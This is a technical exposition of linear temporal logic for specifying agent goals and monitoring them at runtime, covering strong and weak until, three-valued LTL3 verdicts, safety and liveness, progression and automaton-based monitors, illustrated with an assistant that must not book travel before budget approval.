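If we assume only that half, meaning that φ holds until τ or else forever, the same proof gives φ W τ. To recover the strong until, we have to add F τ, either as a premise or as a goal A(τ). "Achieve, then maintain" and triggered maintenance need the same addition, since both use M with an event that ends it. Plain maintenance and "achieve, then maintain forever" don't need it, because no event ends them.

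Dastani and colleagues switch between the weak and strong until without saying so. To explain why the rules for "maintain" and "maintain until" are similar, they remark that G φ is equivalent to φ U ⊥, which is true of the weak until. Later they exclude ⊥ from the proposition because φ U ⊥ is false in LTL, which is true of the strong until.

The proposition also applies from the moment the goal becomes active, which can be later than the moment the agent receives it. Suppose a user asks the assistant to keep a room reserved at all times, and the room isn't reserved yet. The assistant suspends the goal, reserves the room and then maintains the reservation. G *reserved* is false if evaluated at the moment of the request, but the proposition covers only the moments after the reservation. Most users would be satisfied with that, but they might be less satisfied if the condition were a safety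 rule that the agent was already breaking.

The trace in the proposition consists of the agent's beliefs: whatever the agent has recorded as true at each moment, with everything else counted as false. These beliefs serve as the labelling function, so the proof can be no more reliable than they are. For example, an assistant that mistakes a draft approval for a signed one and then books travel satisfies the travel rule on the trace of its beliefs but violates it on the trace of what happened.

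### Accepting any formula as a goal

A fixed list of patterns leaves out most formulas. Other designers let the user write any or nearly any formula and have the agent work out how to act on it. Richens and colleagues cite work going back to 2009 that uses LTL for agents' instructions, goals and safety constraints. One more recent system, *DeepLTL* (2024), trains a policy to follow formulas given as instructions. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models.

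Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza took this approach to planning in 1996. Their planner searches forward through possible sequences of actions and uses a rewriting method called progression to track what the rest of the plan must satisfy. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) credits them with the progression rules for the temporal operators. When an action makes the goal unattainable, the planner abandons that branch of the search. A plan is finite, so Bacchus and Kabanza treat its last state as repeating forever.

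This handles nested formulas, for which Dastani and colleagues have no rules. But the planner needs a model of what every action does, and the search can become very large because it has to distinguish situations that look the same but leave different parts of the goal unfinished. The model also has to include whatever the agent is waiting for. If approving the budget isn't among the actions in the model, no plan satisfies (¬*b*) U *a*, whereas the empty plan satisfies (¬*b*) W *a*. The planner would at least report the failure in advance, while the agent of Dastani and colleagues would wait without detecting the problem.

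Dastani and colleagues worried that accepting arbitrary formulas would require extensive changes to an agent programming language. Koen Hindriks, Wiebe van der Hoek and Birna van Riemsdijk had made such a change to GOAL in 2009. Their agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead and avoids actions that would lead to a violation within that range. This reduces the computation needed for each decision and lets the agent react to surprises, but it can miss a violation that lies further off. Suppose a robot must never let its battery run out, and it looks three steps ahead. With four steps of charge left and the charger five steps away, it detects no violation, although it can no longer reach the charger in time.

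An agent may already have other things to do when it receives an instruction. In *Giving Instructions in Linear Temporal Logic*, Gutierrez, Kraus and colleagues (2022) study an agent that receives an LTL formula as a task while it is subject to safety requirements, also in LTL, that nobody can change or override. The agent's actions have costs, which it must cover from a limited budget. The formula alone doesn't determine how much else the agent may sacrifice to carry out the task, so they define a range of interpretations, from performing the task only if everything else can stay as it was to dropping everything to get it done.

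Suppose the assistant's task is F *b*, to book travel at some point, and the travel rule is one of its safety requirements. On the most cautious interpretation, it won't book if the trip clashes with a meeting it has already arranged. On the most urgent interpretation, it can give up the meeting but still can't book without approval. The user has to choose an interpretation as well as a formula, and the agent has to check whether it can satisfy the task, the safety requirements and the budget together.

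Agents often have several such tasks at once. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan, 2024) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to do a soil experiment in one place and recharge in another, but has only enough charge to reach one of them. It can achieve both goals only if it recharges first. In many earlier agent languages, the programmer had to foresee such conflicts and write code for them. Yao and colleagues let the agent choose at each step which goal to advance, to collect as much total reward as possible.

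To do this, the agent needs to know how far along each goal is. Yao and colleagues turn each formula into a reward machine, a device that changes state when certain events occur and gives a reward. For the goal of reaching a certain cell without falling into a hole, (¬*hole*) U *at-cell*, the machine has three states. It stays in the first while neither event occurs. If the rover reaches the cell, the machine moves to the second state and gives a reward of 1. If the rover falls into a hole, the machine moves to the third and gives a reward of minus infinity. In both cases the agent then drops the goal. Every new observation updates the machines of all the goals, so a visit to one location can count towards several of them. The plans for reaching a goal can be written by a programmer or learned by trial and error.

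In return, Yao and colleagues accept a smaller language, in which the formula after G or to the left of U can't contain temporal operators. This excludes the rule for a budget that runs out repeatedly, G(*exhausted* → ((¬*b*) U *a*)), which is one of the six types of Dastani and colleagues. The ordinary travel rule can still be written, but to appear on the right of U, the approval has to be one of the agent's own state goals, which come with plans for achieving them. The assistant would then be expected to get the approval, whereas the agent of Dastani and colleagues only waits for it. A programmer who wants the assistant to wait can write the weak form, ((¬*b*) U *a*) ∨ G ¬*b*.

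The language also refers to finite runs, which affects when the agent receives its rewards. It receives the reward for reaching the cell as soon as it gets there, and it fails as soon as it falls into a hole. For a goal of the form G ψ, such as never letting the battery run out, the agent fails as soon as it violates ψ, but it receives the reward only in the last state of the run.

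## When a finite prefix already violates a goal

Many different traces begin with the same prefix, and the usual test for a violation takes all of them into account. A prefix *u* violates a goal *g* when no infinite sequence *w* makes *uw* satisfy *g*, where *uw* is the trace that starts with *u* and continues with *w*. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call such a prefix bad and define good prefixes as the counterpart:

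- *u* is a bad prefix for *g* if *uw* violates *g* for every infinite *w*.
- *u* is a good prefix for *g* if *uw* satisfies *g* for every infinite *w*.

Here *w* can be any infinite sequence of sets of atomic propositions, even one that the finance office would never bring about.

For the travel rule, (¬*b*) U *a*, a prefix with no booking and no approval is neither good nor bad. Adding an unapproved booking makes it bad, and adding an approval makes it good.

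Any extension of a bad prefix is bad, because every trace that begins with the longer prefix also begins with the shorter one. A violation is therefore permanent. It has a definite first moment, since a trace with a bad prefix has a shortest one. The same is true of good prefixes. Because a trace satisfies ¬*g* exactly when it violates *g*, the bad prefixes of *g* are the good prefixes of ¬*g*.

A goal can be violated before anything has happened. No trace satisfies F *b* ∧ G ¬*b*, which requires the assistant to book at some point and also never to book, so even the empty prefix is bad, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the goal.

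### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, turn this classification into a logic called LTL3. It has the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them on finite prefixes. A formula is true on its good prefixes, false on its bad prefixes and inconclusive on all others. They intend it for a monitor, a procedure that reads a run moment by moment and reports a verdict on a formula.

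One of their examples has the same form as the travel rule. A C++ program sets up its global objects before its main routine starts, in an order the language doesn't define. If the program starts a thread during this phase, the thread may use an object that doesn't exist yet. The goal is (¬*spawn*) U *init*, which means that no thread starts until initialisation is complete. A monitor should raise an alarm if a thread starts before then and report success once initialisation is complete. Until one of these happens, it should report that the result is still undecided.

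With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to report true or false during that waiting period. "False" would be a false alarm, and "true" would be premature because a thread could start a moment later. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, state two principles for verdicts on unfinished runs. Impartiality forbids a verdict of true or false while some continuation would lead to the opposite result, so no two-valued logic can be impartial. Anticipation requires the verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same result. LTL3 follows both principles, which together determine when it reports true or false.

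"Inconclusive" means that the trace recorded so far doesn't settle the verdict. The complete trace either satisfies the goal or violates it, so Amjad and colleagues treat the third value as a placeholder for a missing truth value. The value also doesn't indicate how likely a violation is, so an assistant that is about to pay for an unapproved flight gets the same verdict as one that somebody has switched off.

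### Which prefixes decide "until" and "before"

One occurrence of *a* satisfies F *a*, and one occurrence of *b* violates G ¬*b*. Since either event can still happen after any finite prefix, F *a* has no bad prefixes and G ¬*b* has no good prefixes.

For *p* U *q*, assume *p* and *q* are independent, so any combination of truth values can occur at any moment. The prefix is inconclusive as long as *p* is true and *q* is false at every moment. The first moment that breaks this pattern decides the verdict. If *q* is true at that moment, the prefix is good, because *p* has held at every earlier moment. If *q* is false, then *p* is false too, and the prefix is bad. Amjad and colleagues make the same point about a prefix in which only *p* has been true. Adding a moment with *q* makes it good, and adding a moment with neither makes it bad.

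None of this depends on whether the until is strong or weak, and the two forms in fact get the same verdict on every finite prefix:

1. *p* U *q* and *p* W *q* disagree only about traces in which *p* is true and *q* is false at every moment.
2. If some moment of a prefix breaks that pattern, none of its continuations is such a trace. The two formulas agree on all of them, so their verdicts are the same.
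3. If no moment of a prefix breaks the pattern, both formulas are inconclusive, since a next moment with *q* would satisfy both and a next moment with neither *p* nor *q* would violate both.

A monitor therefore can't distinguish the strong until from the weak one. The two forms of "before" are untils with *a* ∧ ¬*b* on the right, so the same argument applies to them. The table gives the decisive prefixes for the travel rule and related rules, assuming *a* and *b* are independent.

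| Goal | Bad prefixes | Good prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| F *a* | none | *a* has happened |
| G ¬*b* | *b* has happened | none |
| (¬*b*) U *a* and (¬*b*) W *a* | *b* has happened with no *a* at that moment or earlier | *a* has happened with no *b* earlier |
| (¬*b*) U (*a* ∧ ¬*b*) and (¬*b*) W (*a* ∧ ¬*b*) | *b* has happened with no *a* earlier | *a* has happened with no *b* at that moment or earlier |
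| F *a* → ((¬*b*) U *a*) | *a* has happened, and *b* happened before the first *a* | *a* has happened with no *b* earlier |

The choice between inclusive and non-inclusive forms affects verdicts, unlike the choice between strong and weak forms. If the approval and the first booking happen at the same moment, the prefix is good for the inclusive rule and bad for the non-inclusive one.

Some of Greenman and colleagues' respondents misread U as W. This mistake never changes a monitor's verdict on such rules, though it can matter to a planner. Replacing U with W also leaves the verdicts unchanged for G(*exhausted* → ((¬*b*) U *a*)), the rule for a budget that runs out repeatedly. In both versions, a prefix is bad once the assistant books after the budget runs out and before a new approval. Neither version has a good prefix, because the budget can always run out again.

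The argument requires *p* and *q* to be independent. Eisner and Fisman discuss the extreme case *p* U *false*, where the awaited event is impossible. No trace satisfies this formula, so the empty prefix is already bad, whereas *p* W *false* is equivalent to G *p* and remains inconclusive as long as *p* holds. The verdicts for the two forms also differ if *p* and *q* can never be false together. For example, every trace satisfies (¬*a*) W *a* because *a* is always either true or false, so the empty prefix is good. The strong version, (¬*a*) U *a*, is equivalent to F *a* and remains inconclusive until the approval arrives.

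The last row of the table is the scope formula of Dwyer and colleagues, "no *b* before *a*", which is true of any trace without *a*. A prefix in which *b* happens first is therefore inconclusive, and the full trace satisfies the formula only if *a* never happens. No finite prefix can confirm that *a* will never happen, so the only definite verdict still possible is violation, when *a* happens.

In the travel example, the scope formula ties the alarm to the wrong event. Suppose the assistant books flights on Monday without approval and the finance office approves the budget on Thursday. A monitor for the scope formula reports the violation only on Thursday, in response to the finance office's approval. A monitor for the precedence formula, (¬*b*) W *a*, reports it on Monday.

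### Safety, guarantee and liveness

When every prefix of an infinite trace is inconclusive, the trace can satisfy or violate the goal, depending on the goal. If the assistant never books and the approval never comes, every prefix is inconclusive for both (¬*b*) W *a* and (¬*b*) U *a*, but the trace satisfies the first and violates the second. Theorists describe this difference by classifying properties according to their prefixes. A property is a set of traces, and a formula defines the set of traces that satisfy it.

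- A safety property is one whose every violation shows in a bad prefix: each trace outside the property has one.
- A guarantee property, also called a co-safety property, is one whose every satisfaction shows in a good prefix: each trace in the property has one.
- A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so every prefix has a continuation that satisfies it.

Lamport informally described safety as the requirement that something bad does not happen, and liveness as the requirement that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider defined liveness by prefixes in *Defining Liveness* (1985). Amjad and colleagues remark that guarantee is another reasonable way to make Lamport's idea of liveness precise. The two definitions differ on the strong until, which requires something good to happen eventually and is a guarantee property. It is not a liveness property, because an unapproved booking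 is a bad prefix for it.

G ¬*b* and the weak forms of "until" and "before" are safety properties. So is the scope formula, since any violation can be detected at the first *a*. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a signal that never changes, which in LTL is (G *a*) ∨ (G ¬*a*). Any trace that violates this property contains a change, and the prefix ending with that change is bad. They also cite a syntactic test by the computer scientist A. Prasad Sistla. A formula defines a safety property if its negations apply only to atomic propositions and its only temporal operators are G and X.

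The strong forms are guarantee properties but not safety properties, because the trace in which neither event happens violates them but has no bad prefix. F *a* and the meeting goal, F(*m* ∧ (*available* U *occurs*)), are guarantee properties and also liveness properties. If a participant drops out after the assistant has arranged the meeting, the assistant can still arrange another, so no prefix violates the goal, however many meetings are cancelled.

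A deadline makes a property both a safety property and a guarantee property. For example, an observer needs at most three moments (0, 1 and 2) to know whether the budget is approved by moment 2. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) lists returning to a region periodically as a safety property. This is correct if the goal limits the time between visits. Without that limit, the goal becomes G F *region*, and no finite prefix can show whether it is satisfied or violated.

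Abate and colleagues study controllers for physical systems and consider only safety properties, because these require checking only for bad prefixes. An infinite trace satisfies a safety property if none of its prefixes is bad, so a controller meets the goal if it never completes a bad prefix. Their design lets an efficient but unproven controller run the system. Before each step, a checking mechanism simulates the inputs this controller proposes and looks for a path that returns to a region where a reliable backup controller can take over. If the path would complete a bad prefix first, or doesn't reach the region within a fixed number of steps, the mechanism switches away from the unproven controller.

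Avoiding every bad prefix isn't enough to satisfy a guarantee property. An assistant that never books avoids every bad prefix of (¬*b*) U *a*, but it still violates the goal if the approval never comes. If the verdict on a guarantee property stays inconclusive forever, the property is violated.

### Splitting a goal into safety and liveness

Strong until combines a condition that a prefix can violate with one that no prefix can violate. The identity given earlier separates them:

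*p* U *q* = (*p* W *q*) ∧ F *q*

The weak until is a safety property, and F *q* is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property, including those that no LTL formula can express, is likewise the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The proof constructs a safety part and a liveness part for any property *P*. The safety part is the set of all traces that have no prefix bad for *P*. Amjad and colleagues call this set the safety closure of *P*, and it is the smallest safety property that contains *P*. The liveness part consists of *P* and all traces outside the safety part. A trace in both parts must be in *P*, because every other trace in the liveness part is outside the safety part. Every trace in *P* is also in both parts.

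The liveness part has no bad prefixes, because every prefix has a continuation in it. If a prefix is bad for *P*, the safety part excludes all its continuations, so they all belong to the liveness part. If it isn't bad for *P*, some continuation is in *P* and therefore in the liveness part.

For *p* U *q*, with *p* and *q* independent, the construction gives *p* W *q* as the safety part. The liveness part is F(¬*p* ∨ *q*), which is weaker than F *q*. It excludes only the traces in which *p* is true and *q* is false forever, and these are the only traces that satisfy *p* W *q* but not *p* U *q*. The conjunction of *p* W *q* with either F *q* or F(¬*p* ∨ *q*) is equivalent to *p* U *q*, so the liveness part of a property is not unique.

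This also explains why the strong and weak forms have the same bad prefixes, as a property and its safety closure always do. A monitor that looks for violations of (¬*b*) U *a* is therefore in effect checking (¬*b*) W *a*. It cannot detect violations of the strong form's additional requirement, F *a*, that the approval eventually comes.

Amjad and colleagues reach the theorem from the opposite direction. They collect the traces in *P* that have a good prefix, which form the largest guarantee property inside *P*. The remaining traces form a property with no good prefixes, so every property is the union of a guarantee property and one that no prefix can confirm. Applying this to the complement of *P* and taking complements again gives Alpern and Schneider's result. For weak until, the union corresponds to the other identity given earlier, *p* W *q* = (*p* U *q*) ∨ G *p*, where no prefix can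 confirm G *p*.

### Verdicts on several goals do not combine

Monitoring each of an agent's goals separately and combining the verdicts works only in some cases. Negation swaps good and bad prefixes. A prefix is good for φ ∧ ψ exactly if it is good for both φ and ψ, and it is bad for φ ∨ ψ exactly if it is bad for both. But a prefix can be good for φ ∨ ψ without being good for either formula, and bad for φ ∧ ψ without being bad for either.

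Amjad and colleagues use (F *a*) ∨ (F ¬*a*) to illustrate the problem. At the first moment, *a* must be either true or false, so every trace satisfies the formula and the empty prefix is already good. Yet the empty prefix is inconclusive for F *a*, since *a* might never be true, and for F ¬*a*, since *a* might never be false. Both parts of (F *b*) ∨ (F ¬*a*) are also inconclusive on the empty prefix, but so is the whole formula, because *b* might never happen while *a* is always true. Two inconclusive verdicts can therefore combine to either "true" or "inconclusive", so no truth table for "or" can be correct.

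The discrepancy in the first example disappears after one moment, but for (G F *a*) ∨ (F G ¬*a*) it never does. Every trace satisfies this formula, because *a* is either true infinitely often or false from some moment on. Yet neither part gets a definite verdict on any prefix.

When goals are joined with "and", the problem can hide a conflict between them. Suppose a user tells the assistant to get the budget approved, F *a*, and the finance office adds a rule that no approval may be given once it has closed its books for the year. If *c* means that the books close, the rule is G(*c* → G ¬*a*). Now suppose the books close before any approval is given. Separate monitors give an inconclusive verdict for each goal, because F *a* is satisfied if approval comes later and the rule is satisfied if it never comes. No continuation satisfies both goals, so the prefix is bad for F *a* ∧ G(*c* → G ¬*a*).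 Exactly one of the goals will fail, but the prefix doesn't determine which.

In the same situation, the two untils give different results if the travel rule replaces F *a* and the assistant has not booked when the books close. The strong rule, (¬*b*) U *a*, requires an approval that the finance office's rule forbids, so the pair is violated at once. The weak rule, (¬*b*) W *a*, is compatible with the finance office's rule, since the assistant can satisfy both by never booking if no approval comes. A strong until gets the same verdicts as a weak one when each goal is monitored separately, but it can fail much earlier when monitored together with a second goal.

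Violations of this sort can also be hard to explain to a user. Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix informative if it contains everything needed to show why the formula fails. In their example, G(*p* ∨ (X *q* ∧ X ¬*q*)), a moment without *p* already makes the prefix bad, because *q* can't be both true and false at the next moment. But the prefix alone doesn't show the failure, so the user has to notice the contradiction in the formula. The prefix becomes informative one moment later. Bauer and colleagues show that a prefix that violates the equivalent formula G(*p* ∨ F *false*) never becomes informative.

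When the books close, the prefix is bad for the pair of goals F *a* and G(*c* → G ¬*a*) but not informative. It becomes informative only if an approval then arrives and breaks the finance office's rule. If no approval arrives, a monitor that detects only informative prefixes never reports the conflict. Bauer and colleagues argue that monitors should detect all bad prefixes so that they report each violation as early as possible, but they concede that users may then find it harder to see what went wrong.

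### Can LTL3 have an inductive definition?

LTL is defined inductively, so the meaning of a formula comes from the meanings of its parts. Bauer and colleagues concluded in 2008 that LTL3 "cannot be defined inductively on the structure of the formula". They argued that *p* and ¬*p* are both inconclusive on the empty prefix. Combining these two verdicts with "or" gives another inconclusive verdict, but *p* ∨ ¬*p* is true on every prefix.

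In 2026, Amjad and colleagues replied that the argument rules out only definitions that combine verdicts. They instead assign each formula two sets, one of all the finite prefixes and infinite traces that establish it and one of all those that refute it. Including the infinite traces preserves information that the single verdict "inconclusive" discards.

Negation swaps the two sets. A trace or prefix establishes φ ∧ ψ only if it establishes both parts, so the first set is the intersection of the first sets for φ and ψ. For φ ∨ ψ, an ordinary union would leave out some prefixes, so Amjad and colleagues add every prefix whose infinite continuations all lie in the union. They call the result the definitive union.

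In the example (F *a*) ∨ (F ¬*a*), the set that establishes F *a* contains every trace in which *a* is true at some moment, and the set that establishes F ¬*a* contains every trace in which *a* is false at some moment. Neither set contains the empty prefix, but every infinite trace is in at least one of them, so the definitive union correctly adds the empty prefix. For (F *b*) ∨ (F ¬*a*), the definitive union does not add the empty prefix, because an infinite trace in which *b* is never true and *a* is always true is in neither set.

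The same operation detects the conflict over the closed books. The set that refutes a conjunction is the definitive union of the sets that refute its parts. Every infinite continuation after the books close either contains an approval, which refutes the finance office's rule, or contains none, which refutes F *a*. The definitive union therefore includes the prefix that ends when the books close.

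Amjad and colleagues build the establishing set for φ U ψ in steps. They start with the set that establishes ψ now, and each further step adds to the front one moment at which φ must hold. The establishing set is the definitive union of the sets obtained for every number of steps.

Amjad and colleagues prove that these clauses give exactly the LTL3 verdicts on finite prefixes. Keeping only the infinite traces in each set gives the formula's ordinary meaning in LTL. Those infinite traces also determine which prefixes belong to the set, so Amjad and colleagues regard LTL3 as another presentation of LTL rather than a separate logic. They checked all the proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, in more than 2,900 lines.

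A monitor still can't compute the verdict on a combined goal from the verdicts on its parts alone. The new definition avoids this problem by keeping sets that are usually infinite, and its clause for "or" refers to all the infinite continuations of a prefix. The definition specifies what a correct monitor must report, but a program can't list all those continuations, so it needs a finite way to represent them.

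## How a monitor computes the verdict

A monitor can decide whether a prefix is bad using only the set of continuations that would still satisfy the goal. It can therefore discard the prefix and keep a finite description of those continuations, which it updates after every moment. In progression, this description is a formula that the monitor rewrites during the run, while in the automaton method it is a state of a finite machine built before the run starts.

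### Rewriting the goal after every moment

Progression takes a formula φ and the propositions true at the present moment, and returns a formula φ⁺ that the run must satisfy from the next moment on. The rules follow the structure of the formula:

- *p*⁺ is *true* if *p* holds at the present moment, and *false* otherwise.
- (¬φ)⁺ = ¬(φ⁺)
- (φ ∧ ψ)⁺ = φ⁺ ∧ ψ⁺, and similarly for "or" and "if … then"
- (X φ)⁺ = φ
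- (F φ)⁺ = φ⁺ ∨ F φ
- (G φ)⁺ = φ⁺ ∧ G φ
- (φ U ψ)⁺ = ψ⁺ ∨ (φ⁺ ∧ (φ U ψ))

Both forms of until obey the last rule, so the rule for W is the same, with W in place of U.

Suppose neither *a* nor *b* is true at the first moment. Then (¬*b*) U *a* becomes *false* ∨ (*true* ∧ ((¬*b*) U *a*)), which simplifies to (¬*b*) U *a*, so the assistant must still satisfy the same rule from the next moment on.

The table follows two goals through a record of four moments. *T* is the travel rule, (¬*b*) U *a*. *R* is the rule for a budget that can run out repeatedly, G(*n* → ((¬*b*) U *a*)), where *n* means the money has run out. The last two rows show what remains of each goal after each moment, in simplified form.

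| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propositions | none | *a* | *n* | *n*, *b* |
| What remains of *T* | *T* | *true* | *true* | *true* |
| What remains of *R* | *R* | *R* | *T* ∧ *R* | *false* |

The approval at moment 1 turns *T* into *true*, so the prefix is good for the travel rule and later bookings can't change that. The approval leaves *R* unchanged because the money hasn't run out yet. When the money runs out at moment 2, *R* becomes the conjunction of itself and a new copy of *T*. The booking at moment 3 makes that copy false, so the whole conjunction is false.

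If every trace satisfies the formula that remains, the prefix is good. If no trace does, the prefix is bad. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive. Andreas Bauer and Yliès Falcone stated in 2016, without proof, that progression gives the same verdicts as LTL3, and Amjad and colleagues proved it. They first show that a trace satisfies φ exactly if the trace without its first moment satisfies φ⁺, then repeat this step for each moment of the prefix. The result is that progression is sound, meaning its definite verdicts always match those of LTL3, and complete, meaning it misses none of them.

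### Recognising a contradiction

Completeness requires the monitor to recognise a formula that is always true or always false, however it is written. After an approval, F *a* leaves *true* ∨ F *a*, which the ordinary rules for "or" reduce to *true*, but those rules aren't always enough. No trace satisfies X *a* ∧ X ¬*a*, since *a* can't be both true and false at the next moment, so the empty prefix is already bad. But a simplifier that has only the rules for "and", "or" and "not" treats X *a* and X ¬*a* as unrelated statements. It finds the contradiction one moment late, when progression has removed both X's and left *a* ∧ ¬*a*. Amjad and colleagues show the same problem with an "or" formula, (X *a*) ∨ (X ¬*a*), which is always true.

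The delay can also last forever, as it does with the conflict between F *a* and the finance office's rule about closed books, G(*c* → G ¬*a*). If the books close before any approval, progression leaves F *a* ∧ G ¬*a* together with that rule. Each further moment without an approval produces the same formula, which doesn't simplify, so the monitor keeps reporting "inconclusive".

To catch every bad prefix as soon as it occurs, the monitor has to test after each moment whether any trace satisfies the remaining formula. To catch every good prefix, it has to run the same test on the formula's negation. This test is the satisfiability problem for LTL, which is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it in memory polynomial in the formula's length, but it is at least as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Amjad and colleagues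 therefore let implementers choose between a complete test that may be slow and a quick simplifier that misses some verdicts.

The formula being tested can also grow. When progression rewrites φ U ψ, it keeps a copy of the original and adds whatever remains of φ and ψ, so each step can double the formula's length. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of about 2^*k* times the original length after *k* moments.

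Simplification usually prevents this. If the money is still out at moment 3 and the assistant waits, *T* ∧ *R* becomes *T* ∧ *T* ∧ *R*, and deleting the duplicate *T* gives *T* ∧ *R* again. Implementers have found that simplifying after each step keeps formulas manageable in most practical cases, though Grigore Roşu and Klaus Havelund warned in 2005 that some formulas still grow exponentially.

### Building the monitor in advance

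However long the agent runs, the travel rule can leave only three formulas: *T* itself, *true* and *false*. One could work out these formulas and the moves between them beforehand, then look up the next formula at each moment. The automaton method of Bauer and colleagues produces such a lookup table for any LTL formula, using Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a condition on the present moment. The conditions on several arrows from a state may hold at once, so the same trace can produce many runs through the states. The automaton accepts an infinite trace if at least one of these runs passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

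The construction has six steps:

1. Take the goal φ and its negation ¬φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.
3. In each automaton, mark every state from which an accepting run exists.
4. Treat the marked states as the accepting states of an ordinary automaton, which accepts a finite prefix if some run on it ends in a marked state.
5. Make both automata deterministic, so that each prefix leads to exactly one state.
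6. Run the two side by side as a single machine, and merge the states that always give the same verdicts.

The automaton for φ now accepts a prefix exactly if some continuation satisfies φ, and the automaton for ¬φ accepts it exactly if some continuation violates φ. The prefix is bad if the first automaton rejects it and good if the second rejects it. If both accept it, the verdict is inconclusive.

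Starting with two formulas avoids complementing a Büchi automaton, which is much harder than putting a negation sign in front of a formula. Step 4 avoids another problem, which is that some Büchi automata have no deterministic equivalent. Every automaton on finite sequences has one, and the standard power-set construction builds it with one state for each set of states the original automaton could be in.

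For (¬*b*) U *a*, the finished monitor has three states. It starts in a waiting state, whose verdict is "inconclusive", and stays there as long as neither *a* nor *b* is true. When *a* is true, it moves to the "true" state, whether or not *b* is also true. When only *b* is true, it moves to the "false" state. Once in the "true" or "false" state, it stays there. Bauer and colleagues built this monitor for their rule about starting threads, (¬*spawn*) U *init*.

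Step 3 removes the difference between the strong and the weak until. The Büchi automata for (¬*b*) U *a* and (¬*b*) W *a* each have a waiting state and a finished state. The finished state is accepting in both, but the waiting state is accepting only in the automaton for (¬*b*) W *a*. Since an accepting run exists from the waiting state in both automata, step 3 marks both states in each.

### What the construction costs

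Translating a formula into a Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger, and making the automaton deterministic can cause a second exponential increase. The monitor's size can therefore be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. No construction avoids this in general, because Kupferman and Vardi proved that for some formulas, any automaton that recognises all the bad prefixes is doubly exponential in size, even if it is nondeterministic.

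The rule G(*n* → X¹⁰ *a*), where X¹⁰ stands for ten X's in a row, shows where one of the exponentials comes from. It requires an approval exactly ten moments after any moment at which the money runs out. The monitor therefore has to store at which of the last ten moments the money ran out. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each requiring different approvals, so the monitor needs 1,024 states plus one for "false". Progression needs only the formula itself and at most ten further conditions, one for each approval still due, because it computes only the combinations that occur in the run.

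A monitor can avoid the second exponential by delaying steps 4 to 6 until the run. Bauer and colleagues' own program builds the two nondeterministic automata in advance and, during the run, tracks the set of states each could be in. A prefix is bad once the set for φ contains no marked state. This takes more work at each moment than a single lookup, but the program never constructs the full deterministic machine.

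In practice, many monitors are small. Bauer and colleagues applied their construction to 97 usable LTL formulas from the collection behind Dwyer and colleagues' patterns. For the 54 formulas on which a monitor could ever report a definite verdict, the monitor had roughly as many states as the formula had symbols and was always smaller than the two Büchi automata together. They took this as a sign that the worst case is no obstacle for practical specifications. However, those formulas were short, whereas an organisation that imposes dozens of rules on an agent and wants to detect conflicts between them has to monitor their conjunction as one long formula.

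### A cheaper test that can report late

A designer can also reduce the work by having the monitor detect only some bad prefixes. An automaton of only singly exponential size can detect Kupferman and Vardi's informative prefixes, which contain everything needed to show why a formula fails.

The test for informative prefixes uses the negated goal, with the negation signs pushed inward. This formula creates obligations, each of which is either met at the present moment or carried over to the next. A prefix is informative if all of them can be met before it ends. For G *p*, the negation is F ¬*p*, which is met at any moment where *p* is false. The equivalent goal G(*p* ∨ F *false*) has the negation F(¬*p* ∧ G *true*). A moment where *p* is false isn't enough to meet this one, because G *true* carries an obligation over to every later moment. That obligation is trivial but never ends, so no prefix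 is informative.

Two formulas with the same meaning can thus differ in how soon this test reports a violation, or in whether it reports one at all. Kupferman and Vardi sort safety formulas into three levels:

| Level | Which bad prefixes are informative | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally safe | all of them | G *p* |
| Accidentally safe | at least one on every violating trace | G(*p* ∨ X *false*) |
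| Pathologically safe | none on some violating trace | G(*p* ∨ F *false*) |

All three examples mean that *p* always holds. The low-compute test reports a violation immediately for the first, one moment late for the second, and never for the third.

Kupferman and Vardi expected people to write the second and third kinds rarely, since both contain something redundant. They suggest first running the test that needs less computation. If it finds nothing, a second check determines whether the formula is pathologically safe, using only polynomial space. If it is, the user gets a warning that the specification is needlessly complicated. They designed this for model checking, which examines every possible run of a design before anyone uses it. A late report does little harm there, because a single bad prefix of any length exposes the fault, but delay matters more when a monitor is supposed to stop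 an agent.

Testing for informative prefixes takes even less computation for some formulas. Eisner and Fisman describe a restricted class, related to the "simple subset" of the hardware language PSL, for which the size of the automaton that recognises these prefixes grows only in proportion to the size of the formula. Roughly, when a temporal operator joins two conditions in such a formula, at most one of them may also contain temporal operators. The weak form of the travel rule, (¬*b*) W *a*, belongs to this class.

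### Remembering the past in a few bits

In 2002, Havelund and Roşu published a much simpler method for backward-looking rules. The backward form of the travel rule, G(*b* → O *a*), requires an approval no later than any booking. To check it, a monitor needs one bit that records whether *a* has ever been true. At each moment, the monitor first sets the bit if *a* is true, then reports a violation if *b* is true and the bit is not set.

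This works because the present value of every past operator depends only on the present moment and on values from the previous one:

- O φ is true now if φ is true now or O φ was true at the previous moment.
- Y φ is true now if φ was true at the previous moment.
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true at the previous moment.

The monitor keeps one bit for each part of the formula and, at each moment, updates the small parts before the large ones. At the first moment, it treats all earlier values as false because there is no previous moment. The work at each moment is proportional to the length of the formula, and the memory used doesn't grow with the length of the run.

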